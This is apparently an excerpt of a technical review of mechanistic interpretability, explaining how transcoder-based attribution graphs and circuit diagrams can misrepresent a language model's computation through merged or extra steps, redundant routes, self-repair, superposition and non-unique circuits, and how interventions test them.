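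They then tested the groups on a prompt that got a model to give harmful advice about taking pills in 28% of its responses. Switching off a group labeled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, which fits the label well. Switching off another group, "urgent medication reminders", reduced it to zero. The researchers think this second group handles following instructions in general, though an auditor might conclude that the reminders had caused the harmful advice.

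Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to four or five variations on the original prompt. A feature that consistently responds to "Texas" goes into a Texas group, and a later-layer feature active just before "Austin" goes into a "say Austin" group. The grouping follows fixed rules, so a researcher can trace why any feature was placed in its group.

To test the groups, the researchers tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing the first state's features and amplifying the second's. This worked for 73% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The success rate was lower for company founders (42%) and painters' first names (19%). In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the chosen ones did. Making an answer less likely is therefore weak evidence that a group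 has the right label, and redirecting the model to a particular new answer is much stronger evidence.

For the Dallas question, Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with a human annotation:

| | Automatic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Features in groups | 458 | 21 |
| Groups | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Other states' answers changed to Austin | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

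The last row uses automatic groups for the state whose answer was suppressed, so it compares only the amplified features. Choosing those features solely by their influence in the graph, as pruning does, changed at most 6 of the 49 answers. The person who picked 21 features had clearly found ones that matter for "Austin". But about 70% of the influence from the prompt to the output lay outside those features, and the intervention's success did not reveal this.

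## When the drawn steps differ from the model's steps

The number of steps in an attribution graph depends on the type of transcoder, even before anyone prunes the graph or groups its features. With per-layer transcoders, a signal that several layers pass along appears as a series of nodes. With a cross-layer transcoder, a single feature can replace that series because it can write to all later layers.

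Ameisen and colleagues report that paths from prompt to output average 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. They count the shorter paths as an advantage because readers have fewer links to interpret. But the original model is the same in both cases, so the two averages can't both be the number of stages in its computation. The averages also cover only paths that begin at a prompt token. Per-layer graphs lose more influence to error nodes, and longer paths have more steps at which to lose it, so better per-layer transcoders would probably raise the average above 3.7.

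### Repeating a signal and transforming it

In the Copenhagen example, a reader who counts the arrows on the per-layer path will find seven steps, although the subject never changes. The cross-layer version, with features only in layer 1, is the better summary if the later layers only strengthen the signal. It also prevents broken chains, where a per-layer transcoder has no feature for one link and a researcher can't trace the signal back any further.

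But the cross-layer graph also omits what looks like a real step, the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also uses this loop, the cross-layer graph lacks mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the mechanism it describes is not the one the model uses.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examines how such omissions arise. The researchers distinguish repetition from a new step by the directions layers write to in the residual stream. If consecutive layers add to the same direction, a single feature can fairly represent them. If a later layer reads what an earlier one wrote and writes in a different direction, the model has taken two steps. By this test, the Copenhagen series is probably repetition, and the move from Copenhagen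 to Denmark is probably a new step.

### A two-stage network drawn as one stage

Nobody knows the true number of steps in a large language model, so the researchers built a tiny network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
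g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a is true and b is false, e is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If b is true and a is false, f is 1. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same job for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This neuron is 1 only when both XORs are true. An accurate diagram would therefore have arrows from the inputs to the four first-layer neurons, and from those to the answer.

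The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced each layer's output perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second-layer features read only the first layer's results and were active only when the whole expression was true, as in the real network. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Each of four first-layer features was active for only one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the XOR results and the final answer. Another four handled inputs for which one of the XORs is false.

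The network can't produce the answer if the second layer receives nothing from the first. But in a diagram of the cross-layer version, arrows would run directly from the inputs to the answer, and the XOR results would be a side branch with no arrows out. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network looks up its answer in a table and that disabling the XOR neurons would not change it. The usual quality scores, completeness and replacement, would not reveal the mistake. They would be perfect, because the transcoder makes no reconstruction errors and the graph's error nodes would be empty.

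### Why the sparsity penalty rewards shortcuts

To keep feature activity low during training, Ameisen and colleagues charge each active feature

penalty = λ × tanh(c × length of decoder × activation)

where λ and c are constants, and tanh is a function that levels off towards 1 as its input grows. The length is that of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Joined lengths grow slowly. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer has a decoder of length 1, but if it writes such a vector to two layers, the length is only √2, or about 1.41. If the constants and the activation are all 1, the penalties are:

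| | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | 0.76 |
| One feature that writes to two layers | 0.89 |
| Two features that each write to one layer | 1.52 |

Once a first-layer feature is active, having it also write to the second layer adds 0.13 to the penalty, while a separate second-layer feature adds 0.76. If both solutions reproduce the outputs equally well, training will favour the shortcut of using one feature for both layers.

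A shortcut usually needs more features in total, because it has to cover each combination of inputs separately. The penalty does little to prevent this, since it depends on how many features are active at once, not how many exist. But a transcoder has a fixed number of features, and the researchers acknowledge that such a lookup table may be impossible in a real language model, which has far more than 16 possible inputs.

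They suggest penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is about twice the penalty for writing to one. They had not yet tested this. A reader of an early online version of the paper had tried something similar on Qwen 3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, and saw little change in how feature activity was spread over the layers. So the way the penalty measures length may be only part of the explanation.

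### Evidence from real language models

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in real models, their activity should be concentrated in early layers. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions, with 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from GPT-2 itself.

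Using existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much each layer's features supported the most likely next token over several dozen prompts. Every layer contributed a comparable amount with the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all the support came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that a transcoder skipped a step. A cross-layer transcoder that correctly merged repeated signals would also shift activity to early layers. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different teams, so other differences in training may have contributed.

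More specific evidence comes from the MIT licence, a short legal text included with much open-source software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell".

In the per-layer graph, two groups of features combine to produce the word "sell". One promotes any form of the word, including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form. This graph suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds a correction for the memorised text. In the cross-layer graph, a "say sell" feature gets most of its input from features in the first two layers, which either respond to particular tokens or are always active. This graph suggests that the model has simply memorised the licence.

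A model that relies on grammar should continue a slightly reworded licence sensibly, while one that has only memorised the text might not.

The researchers couldn't find the verb-list features in the cross-layer graph, so they checked whether those features matter outside the licence. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers made the features' activity moderately negative, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention changed the verb form in a licence the researchers had invented.

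These tests make the per-layer account more plausible because they show that the original model responds to something the cross-layer graph omits. They aren't conclusive, since a direction that can change the form of a verb isn't necessarily the one the model uses for this phrase. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate steps are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

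### What a faithful diagram has to get right

Other readers of the early version questioned whether the missing stage in the toy network matters. One argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. They suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than +1 and −1 to see whether the cross-layer version still gave the same outputs.

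The researchers liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. Each would predict the other's answers perfectly, but a diagram of one would show the wrong steps for the other.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the toy function, and asked whether it matters which circuit one observes. This reader also thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the real network has two steps, even if other circuits could compute the same function. In their view, such omissions are systematic because the penalty encourages them.

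The stricter definition matters to auditors whenever they plan to intervene. Someone using the cross-layer diagram of the toy network could predict all 16 outputs correctly but would be wrong about the effect of disabling the first-layer neurons. An auditor who wanted to monitor an intermediate result, such as a model's classification of a request as dangerous, would also be misled if the diagram omitted that result or showed it as having no effect.

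### Special cases that the model doesn't have

Transcoders can be unfaithful even when they replace only one layer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. The layer needs two neurons per input, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On random data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons as its features.

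Olah then repeated one data point, whose first three inputs were 1 and the rest 0, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this data point and produced the answer for it. The transcoder's ordinary features for those three inputs were no longer active on it.

The original layer treats that data point like any other, but the transcoder uses a single dedicated feature for it, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. In a diagram, arrows would run from the three inputs into one box and from that box to three outputs, as if the first output depended on all three inputs. But in the original layer, changing the second input has no effect on the first output.

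Olah found that this kind of memorisation depended on how often the data point recurred, multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. This suggests another explanation for the licence example. The MIT licence is probably among the most repeated passages in transcoder training text, so a transcoder, even a per-layer one, might learn it as a special case when the language model had not.

As a partial remedy, Olah penalized differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the false feature, but the features for the three inputs remained somewhat distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition blurs the Jacobian.

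*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similarity of only about 0.3 (where 1 would mean the same pattern) between the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders and those of the MLP layers they replaced. Almost all of this similarity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. When the researchers retrained transcoders for one layer from a different random starting point, the features that reappeared accounted for only 14–30% of feature activity, depending on transcoder size. An intermediate box in a per-layer graph might therefore disappear if someone retrained the transcoder.

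The same paper has preliminary evidence from two cross-layer transcoders that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer where it read its input. The researchers take this as a sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful, though a feature could also represent a real combination of neurons without resembling any one of them.

A task with a known mechanism gives a more direct comparison. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier research found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. The interpretability company Goodfire applied a cross-layer transcoder to this task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Some features broadly promoted later years, but one affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, and another only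 when it was between 6 and 14. Goodfire notes that such narrow features look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons do. However, it chose the features from a single prompt and thinks combining many prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit.

A diagram can therefore show too many steps, by drawing one repeated signal as seven nodes, or too few, by drawing a two-stage computation as a direct route. An auditor can't correct for this by assuming that the true number of steps lies between the counts in the two graphs, because a cross-layer graph may correctly merge the Copenhagen features but wrongly omit the exchange with Denmark.

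### Depth as a sign of sound reasoning

Some researchers now use the shape of an attribution graph to judge whether a model has reasoned well. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions using documents from a search system. They used three collections of questions that require facts from several passages. For each collection, they made graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

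The longest path in the graph tended to be longer for correct answers, which also had more activity in the middle layers. Incorrect answers had more activity in the early layers. Guo and colleagues interpret long paths as a sign that the model combined information in several steps, and early-layer activity as a sign that it may have matched surface patterns in the documents. They found similar structural differences in Qwen 3 8B.

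Guo and colleagues used the same method for correct and incorrect answers, so the choice of transcoder can't fully explain the pattern. But it could affect what a long path means. Their description suggests per-layer transcoders, and with these a longer path may be the same signal repeated over more layers. Familiarity could also produce the pattern. Transcoders probably reproduce familiar text more accurately, so error nodes would interrupt fewer paths, and models are more likely to answer familiar questions correctly. Path length would then correlate with correctness without measuring reasoning.

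Guo and colleagues also sum the features' contributions by token, so a link in the final graph joins two tokens instead of two features. A longer text could therefore allow a longer path.

With a cross-layer transcoder, most graphs might look shallow whether the answer was right or wrong. Interpreted the same way, the per-layer graph for the MIT licence would suggest several steps of processing and the cross-layer graph would suggest surface matching, even though both describe the same model producing the same word. Guo and colleagues report no comparison with another type of transcoder. Repeating the study with one, or counting a run of similar features as a single step, would show how much of the result depends on the type of transcoder.

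Guo and colleagues' practical results don't depend on how depth is interpreted. A program trained on the graphs was about 11.5% more accurate on average at detecting wrong answers than the model was at judging its own. The team also raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on a harder set of questions by changing how much it attended to the question and the documents. The improvement supports their account of where the model should attend, but doesn't test whether longer paths mean better reasoning.

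In an earlier study, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used per-layer transcoders to make a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, then trained a program to detect wrong steps from these graphs. In arithmetic, the program ranked a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best alternative method. The connections in the graphs added relatively little to the program's performance.

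The program used overall statistics, the activity and influence of the features, and the pattern of connections. Leaving out the connections reduced the score only to 90.9%, while leaving out the feature information reduced it to 88.3%. The feature information included the number of active features in each layer, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a measure of depth, so depth may still have helped.

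The signs of error also differed between tasks. A program trained on arithmetic scored 57% on word problems, while a simple method that used only the model's output scores reached 63%. If sound reasoning had a characteristic shape, the program should have done better on word problems.

Matching outputs don't show that a replacement model's steps are right. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models of four sizes, which had different types of transcoder. The researchers recognised that the different transcoders could account for differences between the circuits. In the smallest model, the replacement agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, so they concluded that the transcoder's quality couldn't explain why a certain kind of circuit was absent. But the cross-layer transcoder for the Boolean network agreed with the original on every input and still left out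 a stage.

Comparing outputs may not help researchers choose between the two kinds of transcoder. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two performed very similarly as replacements in an image model.

Methods without transcoders can separately check the order of steps. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) trained probes to estimate from a model's activations how deep each step lies in a chain of reasoning. The probes did best on shallow steps in earlier layers and on deeper steps in later layers. This suggests that the model works through such problems at least partly in order, so a graph that places nearly everything in the first two layers is probably missing something. However, the probes can't identify the missing arrows, because information can be present in a layer without the model using it.

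## When parallel, redundant and superposed computation is drawn as one route

Many circuit diagrams show several routes from the prompt to the output, but captions, talks and hurried readers tend to reduce these to the most prominent one and turn it into a sequence that the network doesn't follow.

### Routes that work together

Ameisen and colleagues' diagram of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 shows separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size. To test it, they reversed the activity of selected features. The model answered 98 instead of 95 when they reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, and 91 when they reversed those for a second number ending in 9.

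In both experiments, the last digit changed and the tens digit didn't. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits. The 98 could be explained if the model added 9 to itself, got a last digit of 8 and took the tens digit from the other routes, but the same reasoning wrongly predicts 92 in the other experiment. When the researchers reversed the features for "6 + 9" together, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if it had lost the last digit but kept the approximate size.

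Order does matter within each route. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold, so it can't detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both equal 5. Each number contributes a fixed amount to the feature's input, so the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total as those for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore exceed the threshold too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs an intermediate stage, such as the "6 + 9" features, to represent the result. An accurate description of the addition circuit therefore has several short parallel sequences that meet at the end.

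Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its calculation was different. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it how it had arrived at 95, and its response described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone.

The answer of 98 isn't evidence against the model's account that it carried the one, because carrying also gives 98 for 39 + 59. The internal measurements are better evidence, because the model's rough estimate remained when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features, whereas in column addition the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits.

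The routes in the addition example supply different parts of the answer, but two routes can also support the same word for different reasons. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. One route starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from Jordan's name and passes through features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

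Suppressing the features at the start of either route had a large effect on the output but a much smaller effect on the other route. A caption saying that the model recognises Jordan, recalls his sport and names it would leave out the first route. A reader would then have no reason to expect suppressing the "sport" features to affect the output so much.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram by Lindsey and colleagues has two branches that meet near the answer. One leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and the other from "capital" to "say a capital". This example is even easier to retell as a chain, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but the chain leaves out the second branch. Suppressing "Dallas" led the model to name other state capitals and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led it to give answers that weren't capitals.

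Lindsey and colleagues conclude that this two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't use Texas. To check that the Texas step is real, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a matching question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, but it doesn't measure the shortcut, which the California features may have outweighed. Suppressing "Dallas" doesn't measure it either, because both routes start there.

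The online review *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review* describes the model activating "Dallas", then "Texas", then combining "Texas" with "capital" to produce "Austin", which the reviewer writes "felt like watching it reason". This description includes both branches but omits the shortcut. This matters if someone takes the correct answer as evidence that the model can combine two facts, because a model with a shortcut may have memorised the answer.

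Omitted routes could do more harm in medicine. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The most prominent route led through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, to "visual disturbances". Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder or bile duct disease.

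In a more complicated case, they found many rules of thumb contributing in parallel, some less clinically sound than others. A diagram that showed only the soundest route would make the model look better at diagnosis than it is.

Following one route can also mislead a reader about how its two ends are related. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and ducking saves the hiker's life. Each link is correct, but the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

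Arrows from A to B and from B to the output don't establish that the output depends on A. Mueller expects this inference to fail in most neural networks unless B is a bottleneck through which A's influence has to pass. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model evaluated (4 + 5) * 3, the features for "4 + 5" had opposing effects. They helped the model reach 27 but also promoted 9, the wrong answer.

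### Causes that a removal test misses

The usual way to find out whether part of a network matters is to remove it, but this can fail, as another of Mueller's examples shows. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one at a time suggests that neither broke it. Philosophers call cases like this overdetermination.

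Suppose that a node in a network switches fully on when its input reaches 1, and that two earlier nodes, A and B, each supply 1:

| Removed | Input | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | On |
| A | 1 | On |
| B | 1 | On |
| A and B | 0 | Off |

When nodes A and B can each switch on node C alone, a researcher who removes one at a time will see no change in C and draw no arrow from either. Some programs instead delete each dispensable connection before they test the next. Such a program will delete the connection it tests first, whether A's or B's, and keep the second because C now depends on it. The diagram then shows one cause where the network has two, and it will still pass a test of whether the circuit is enough to switch C on.

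An attribution graph would show both arrows, each with a value of +1, because the method divides the input without removing anything. So whether a diagram omits a real cause depends partly on how the researchers computed the arrows.

Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in neural networks usually add up, so removing one has at least some effect. Researchers had already found a related problem, though, in which one cause takes over when another fails. In the bottle example, Billy's rock would arrive a moment after Suzy's and break the bottle only if hers missed.

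Wang and colleagues found such backups in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They had identified three "name mover" heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they disabled all three to check that they hadn't missed any, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. They then identified eight other heads that had taken over the copying. Before the intervention, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally and two had copied "John".

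An attribution graph wouldn't solve this problem, because it leaves out any backup feature that is inactive on the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much their circuit was missing. They disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, and compared how strongly each still preferred Mary. If the circuit lacked a backup, the full model should keep more of its preference. The two preferences stayed close when the researchers disabled random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original preference of 3.56.

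A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer matched the intact model more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. But it did clearly worse when the researchers disabled random heads or whole classes of heads. The simpler circuit would make a cleaner diagram and pass the most common test, but an auditor who relied on it would wrongly expect disabling the name movers to stop the behaviour.

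The middle step of Wang and colleagues' three-step summary, removing the name that occurs twice, also takes more than one route. Two kinds of head detect, by different means, that "John" has occurred before. The heads that use this result then send the name movers two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it first occurred. Both signals matter, though the position signal has the larger effect.

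Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes attention layers that compensate for one another even in language models trained without dropout. It also reports that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. This may be a second source of repair, since those layers would lower the score less when the signal for that token is weaker.

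*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the study of self-repair from particular tasks to ordinary text. The researchers removed individual heads from Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and measured the effect over a million tokens. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in its later layers, but not completely, so the output still changed slightly. Removing a head will therefore often make it look less important than it is, but will rarely make it look irrelevant.

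Later work has found signs of redundancy in larger models. Kamath and colleagues, for example, suspected that some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku were taking over from others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study of Llama 2 7B in which several pathways write the answer in parallel while the model reasons in text, each taking it from a different part of the context, such as the question or the reasoning so far. A diagram with one arrow into the answer could be correct about that pathway and still mislead an auditor about what would happen if the pathway were removed.

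### Boxes that aren't parts of the network

Unlike an attention head, a box in an attribution graph usually isn't a part of the model that an experimenter can switch off. Its features are spread over many neurons, often in several layers, and those neurons also contribute to other features. The "Texas" box is therefore a unit of the decomposition, and no one could remove a matching set of neurons without disturbing other features.

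In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from its being present in the activations to its explaining the network's computation. A label that describes a feature well doesn't show that the network uses that feature. They cite a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Stronger claims require intervening on the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

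Superposition also distorts the connections between features. The virtual weight between two features depends on how much the direction that one writes overlaps with the direction that the other reads, and features in superposition can't all avoid overlapping. Suppose that a network stores five features in two dimensions by spacing their directions evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart and the other pairs are 144° apart, so the overlaps are

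cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81

A feature's overlap with itself is 1. Two of these features could be unrelated and never active together, but still have a weight of −0.81 between them.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these accidental connections in small networks. They trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random starting point. The weights that the task needed were clearly positive both times, but the accidental weights in the two networks were unrelated. In a more complicated network, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones wouldn't have separated them.

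In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference in a one-layer model trained on real text. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. When this weight affects a prediction at all, it makes the prediction worse.

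This model produces the "E" because all three of its routes give it a fairly high score. The direct route from the current token gives its highest score to "Mrs", the route through attention to "ely", and the route through the MLP layer to "ATION". A diagram of only the strongest connection in each route would therefore show three wrong continuations and omit "E".

Strong connections can also cancel out. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite direction, so the two inputs add up to a roughly constant value. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens help explain when the feature is active, because they keep it from responding to those tokens.

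The size of a weight is a poor guide on its own, because Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to tokens that do occur in Chinese.

They had more success ranking weights by their effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect barely changed the model's accuracy at predicting text. But the 2.9-million-parameter model has about 331 million weights when written in terms of features and tokens, and the researchers estimate that tens of millions of these are helpful. So removing interference didn't uncover a circuit small enough to draw, although describing the model with better features might.

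Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem, because two features that are never active together can't have an arrow between them, however large the weight. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying single prompts. But if two unrelated features are active on the same prompt, interference will still contribute to the arrow between them.

The interference behind such an arrow does affect the model, so the arrow isn't an error. Interference may even be one reason carefully altered inputs can fool neural networks. Olah and colleagues think alignment work can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. An auditor who tests a model with unusual inputs has more reason to worry about them, because such inputs are more likely to activate combinations of features that were rare in training.

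### Different circuits that pass the same tests

When a network has redundant routes, more than one circuit may reproduce its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every circuit in a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed a single XOR. They ran each possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

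They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, accepting any gate that fitted a neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a strict intervention test didn't show which algorithm the network used.

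The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons spare. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

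These numbers probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, and XOR is a weak test of any explanation because it has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise). With a language model, researchers can use far more varied inputs to rule out explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but think that anyone who believes the problem disappears should have to show that it does.

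They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control what a network does, several explanations may be equally useful. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model computed an answer or retrieved a memorized one needs evidence that rules out one of them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were. For each model, they ran a pruning program three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, producing 75 circuits.

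In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of only 36.6% of all the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only slightly more, 38.5%, so most of the difference came from rerunning the program on a new sample of words. Someone comparing the diagrams might mistake this variation for evidence that the model copies rare words by a different method from common ones.

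To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all bands and added those found for only one. In the largest model, the additions helped with the other bands 97% as much as with their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers also swapped internal activity between bands and found it interchangeable. They conclude that the program had picked different circuits from a group that all carry out the same computation.

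To check that these tests can detect real differences, the researchers trained small models to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of the models, the two rules relied on different components, and the same procedure correctly found different circuits and different behaviour. A second task, in which a verb has to agree with its subject, gave a similar pattern of results to the copying experiment.

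The copying circuits shared a recognisable mechanism, in which some heads record the preceding word and others use that record to find what to copy. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism appeared in the circuits for every band, so the circuits differed mostly in their supporting connections. This is good evidence against treating every difference between two diagrams as a difference in mechanism. It answers Méloux and colleagues less well, because their explanations of one network included different algorithms.

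Repeating the search can help auditors tell the two apart. Of the connections common to all bands, 57–82% appeared in all three runs, depending on the model, compared with 1–2% of connections found in only one band. An arrow that appears in one run but not the next is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to the prompts that produced it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because two similar diagrams can represent different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2026 study of the Mary-and-John task in which the same name mover head received entirely different internal signals depending on how the sentence was constructed, although its role in the diagram would have stayed the same.

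Researchers often test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including those that aren't part of the circuit. This can conceal how much the choice of arrows matters. In the copying experiment, it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A reader who learns that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour will probably assume that the arrows in the diagram are sufficient, when the result may depend heavily on connections the diagram leaves out.

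The nodes in these circuits were attention heads and MLP layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether circuits made of transcoder features vary as much. It also treated each connection as the same at every token position, so it could have missed differences between positions.

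## How a causal reading can be tested and corrected

A causal reading of a circuit diagram implies predictions that researchers can test in the original model. If one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to C, switching off A should reduce activity in B and then in C. But some of these predictions are almost certain to hold, so confirming them is weak evidence for the diagram.

### What an intervention holds fixed

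Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate what the MLP layers in that range would output if a feature had a different activation, such as zero or the opposite of its original value. They hold those outputs fixed, run the original model onward from the end of the range, and record the effects on other features and the next token. They keep attention patterns as they were before the change.

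Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. A feature in layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model, layer 3's output may partly depend on layer 2's. If the researchers altered layer 2, let layer 3 respond and then altered layer 3 as well, they would apply part of the change twice.

The drawback is that knock-on effects can't develop inside the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the change weakens a feature in layer 3, layers 4 and 5 will still write what the researchers calculated at the start. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features in the range one layer at a time. This captures the knock-on effects, but errors build up because the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream.

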